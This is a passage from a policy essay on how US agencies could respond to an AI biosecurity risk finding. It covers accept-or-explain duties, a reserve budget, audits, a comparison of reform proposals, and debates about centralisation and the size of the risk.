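On day 30, a White House official with authority over the agencies assigns each recommendation to a named person. The head of NIST must test DNA screening systems sooner than planned. The energy secretary must repeat the trial with more people, and the health secretary must review the stockpile. The commerce secretary asks the developer to strengthen its safeguards.

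By day 90, each owner must reply in writing, either accepting the recommendation, accepting part of it, or refusing and explaining why. HHS agrees to review the stockpile but refuses to buy more of one drug because the manufacturer could not deliver it for two years, which may be a good reason. If the White House official disagrees, the president can settle the matter.

The US already has an accept-or-explain duty in transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations. The transportation secretary must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and can refuse one but must give reasons. Under a similar duty in biosecurity, an official who refused a recommendation could put secret details in a classified annex.

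**A budget line.** Congress has already set aside $20 million for first responses to such findings and authorized several agencies to spend it. NIST receives $6 million and the Energy Department $8 million, so they can start without cutting other work. The remaining $6 million is not enough for large purchases, which must go into the next budget request. The White House official certifies whether that request is adequate.

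Congress receives a report on day 120. The public version includes the finding, the dissent and each owner's reply. Committees can then question the health secretary about the drug or fund a different one.

An **outside audit after one year** would have GAO check whether the owners did what they promised, and independent scientists check whether the original finding still holds for newer models. There is some precedent for letting outsiders see sensitive evidence. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and described its review as the first of its kind.

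This design still depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer refuses to strengthen its safeguards, the commerce secretary can only report the refusal, unless Congress has adopted something like Harvard's regulator.

### Where each proposal would stall

The same finding would not get as far under any single proposal. The table assumes that current laws stay the same except where a proposal would change them.

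| Proposal | Step at which it would probably stall | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House office or deputy adviser | Written reply | The official could assign the work, but agencies would have no legal duty to accept it or explain a refusal |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office | Joint judgement | The office would have no clear role in judging misuse, and others might doubt its neutrality |
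| Well-funded CAISI | Named owners | CAISI could report the danger but not give work to HHS or Energy |
| Harvard's regulator | Named owners outside the regulator | It could order the developer to act but could not make HHS review the stockpile |
| RAND's layered strategy | Named owners | Many bodies would see the warning, and each might expect another to respond |
| Panjabi's triggers | Named owners | Officials would know what should happen but not who had to do it |
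| A bill for yearly assessments | Named owners | Homeland Security would send its report, and other agencies could ignore it |

Most of the proposed designs would stall when someone had to make a particular official responsible. Fixing this would cost little. A president could order agencies to name responsible officials and reply within 90 days without a new law, but a successor could cancel the order, and it would not give those officials any funding.

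### The case against a single centre

Al Mauroni thinks proposals for a central office misunderstand how the US government works. In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, he divides the subject into five jobs:

- preventing natural disease
- responding to bioterrorism
- protecting the armed forces
- keeping laboratories safe
- protecting farms and food

Different agencies do these jobs, and different congressional committees oversee them. Mauroni argues that Congress likes separate budgets for separate groups and would never let a White House office tell it how to fund them. He also thinks OPPR should concentrate on natural outbreaks, because they affect everyone.

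Mauroni is probably right that Congress will not merge the budgets, but an office can review several budgets without merging them, as the drug office does. The design described above is also much narrower than an office for every biological threat, because it deals only with findings about AI and leaves the money for most responses with the agencies. He preferred Biden's biodefence strategy to Trump's because it named lead agencies, which is close to having named owners.

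A more serious objection to using a single office is that when it is wrong, everyone who relies on it will be wrong too. Suppose an assessor has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. Two independent assessors would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one will is 19%. Separate assessments therefore catch more dangers but waste more time on false alarms.

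The benefit of using several agencies depends on their being independent. In the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. They were right, and it helped that they had done their own analysis. But the estimate also claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Much of the evidence for this came from one informant who had made up his story, and having several agencies gave little protection because they relied on the same source.

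This example also shows the limits of recording dissent. The estimate included the disagreement about the tubes, but the government still went to war. A dissent is more useful if someone has to answer it, so the White House official in the worked example should have to explain in writing why he accepted or rejected the FBI's view.

A central office could also come under political pressure. A president might want a reassuring assessment to please AI companies, or an alarming one to gain more control over them. Companies could influence the office by offering its staff jobs or threatening to withdraw their models. Spreading the work among agencies makes such pressure harder to apply but doesn't prevent it, since the agencies all report to the same president. Outside audits and reports to Congress are better protection because the president does not control them.

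The best compromise may be for agencies to assess the evidence separately and for one official to make sure that somebody responds. CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the health department would each reach a view before they met, and the official would not be able to change what they had written.

### Promotion and security in one office

An office that has to help an industry grow may hesitate to call that industry's products dangerous. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until critics persuaded Congress in 1974 to split the two jobs between separate agencies.

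The National Biotechnology Coordination Office would have a similar conflict. Friedrichs wants a proposed Commerce Department body to promote biotechnology, monitor compliance with safety rules and stop irresponsible research, which would create a similar conflict there. CAISI may have the same difficulty, judging by the word "Innovation" in its new name.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would reply that innovation and security often support each other. The laboratories and AI tools that make a biotechnology industry successful can also help a country detect an outbreak and develop a vaccine. Officials who promote the industry also know its scientists, and companies may tell them about problems they would hide from a regulator.

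These are good reasons to involve such officials, but not to let them write the risk judgement. An office that promotes biotechnology could explain how a new safeguard would burden legitimate scientists, and that burden could be considered in the accept-or-explain process. Independent evaluators would still decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Disagreement about the size of the risk

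Experts disagree about how much effort this work deserves. Friedrichs thinks Americans face greater biological risks than at any other time this century, partly because of AI. Mauroni considers the threat from deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents tiny compared with that from natural outbreaks. Both could be right, because a small risk can grow quickly and still be smaller than the risk of a natural pandemic.

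Participants at a workshop summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found no good explanation for why states and terrorists have almost never used biological weapons. The technical barriers seemed low to them, so they wondered whether the taboo against such weapons was stronger than people assume. If so, AI might add little danger because it would mostly help people who do not want to attack.

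The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, despite having millions of dollars and some trained scientists. CSIS sees the case as a sign that the barriers have fallen since the large state programmes of the Second World War, because the cult completed many of the steps with a small team. A sceptic could point out that it still failed. AI would matter a great deal if it supplied what the cult lacked, but much less if the cult's main problems were practical ones that AI cannot yet solve.

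This disagreement is a strong argument against spending billions of dollars on the basis of one test, but a weak one against named owners, written replies and a $20 million reserve, which would cost little even if the danger turned out to be small. The repeat trial and the suspicious DNA orders in the worked example would also give the two sides some of the evidence they need.
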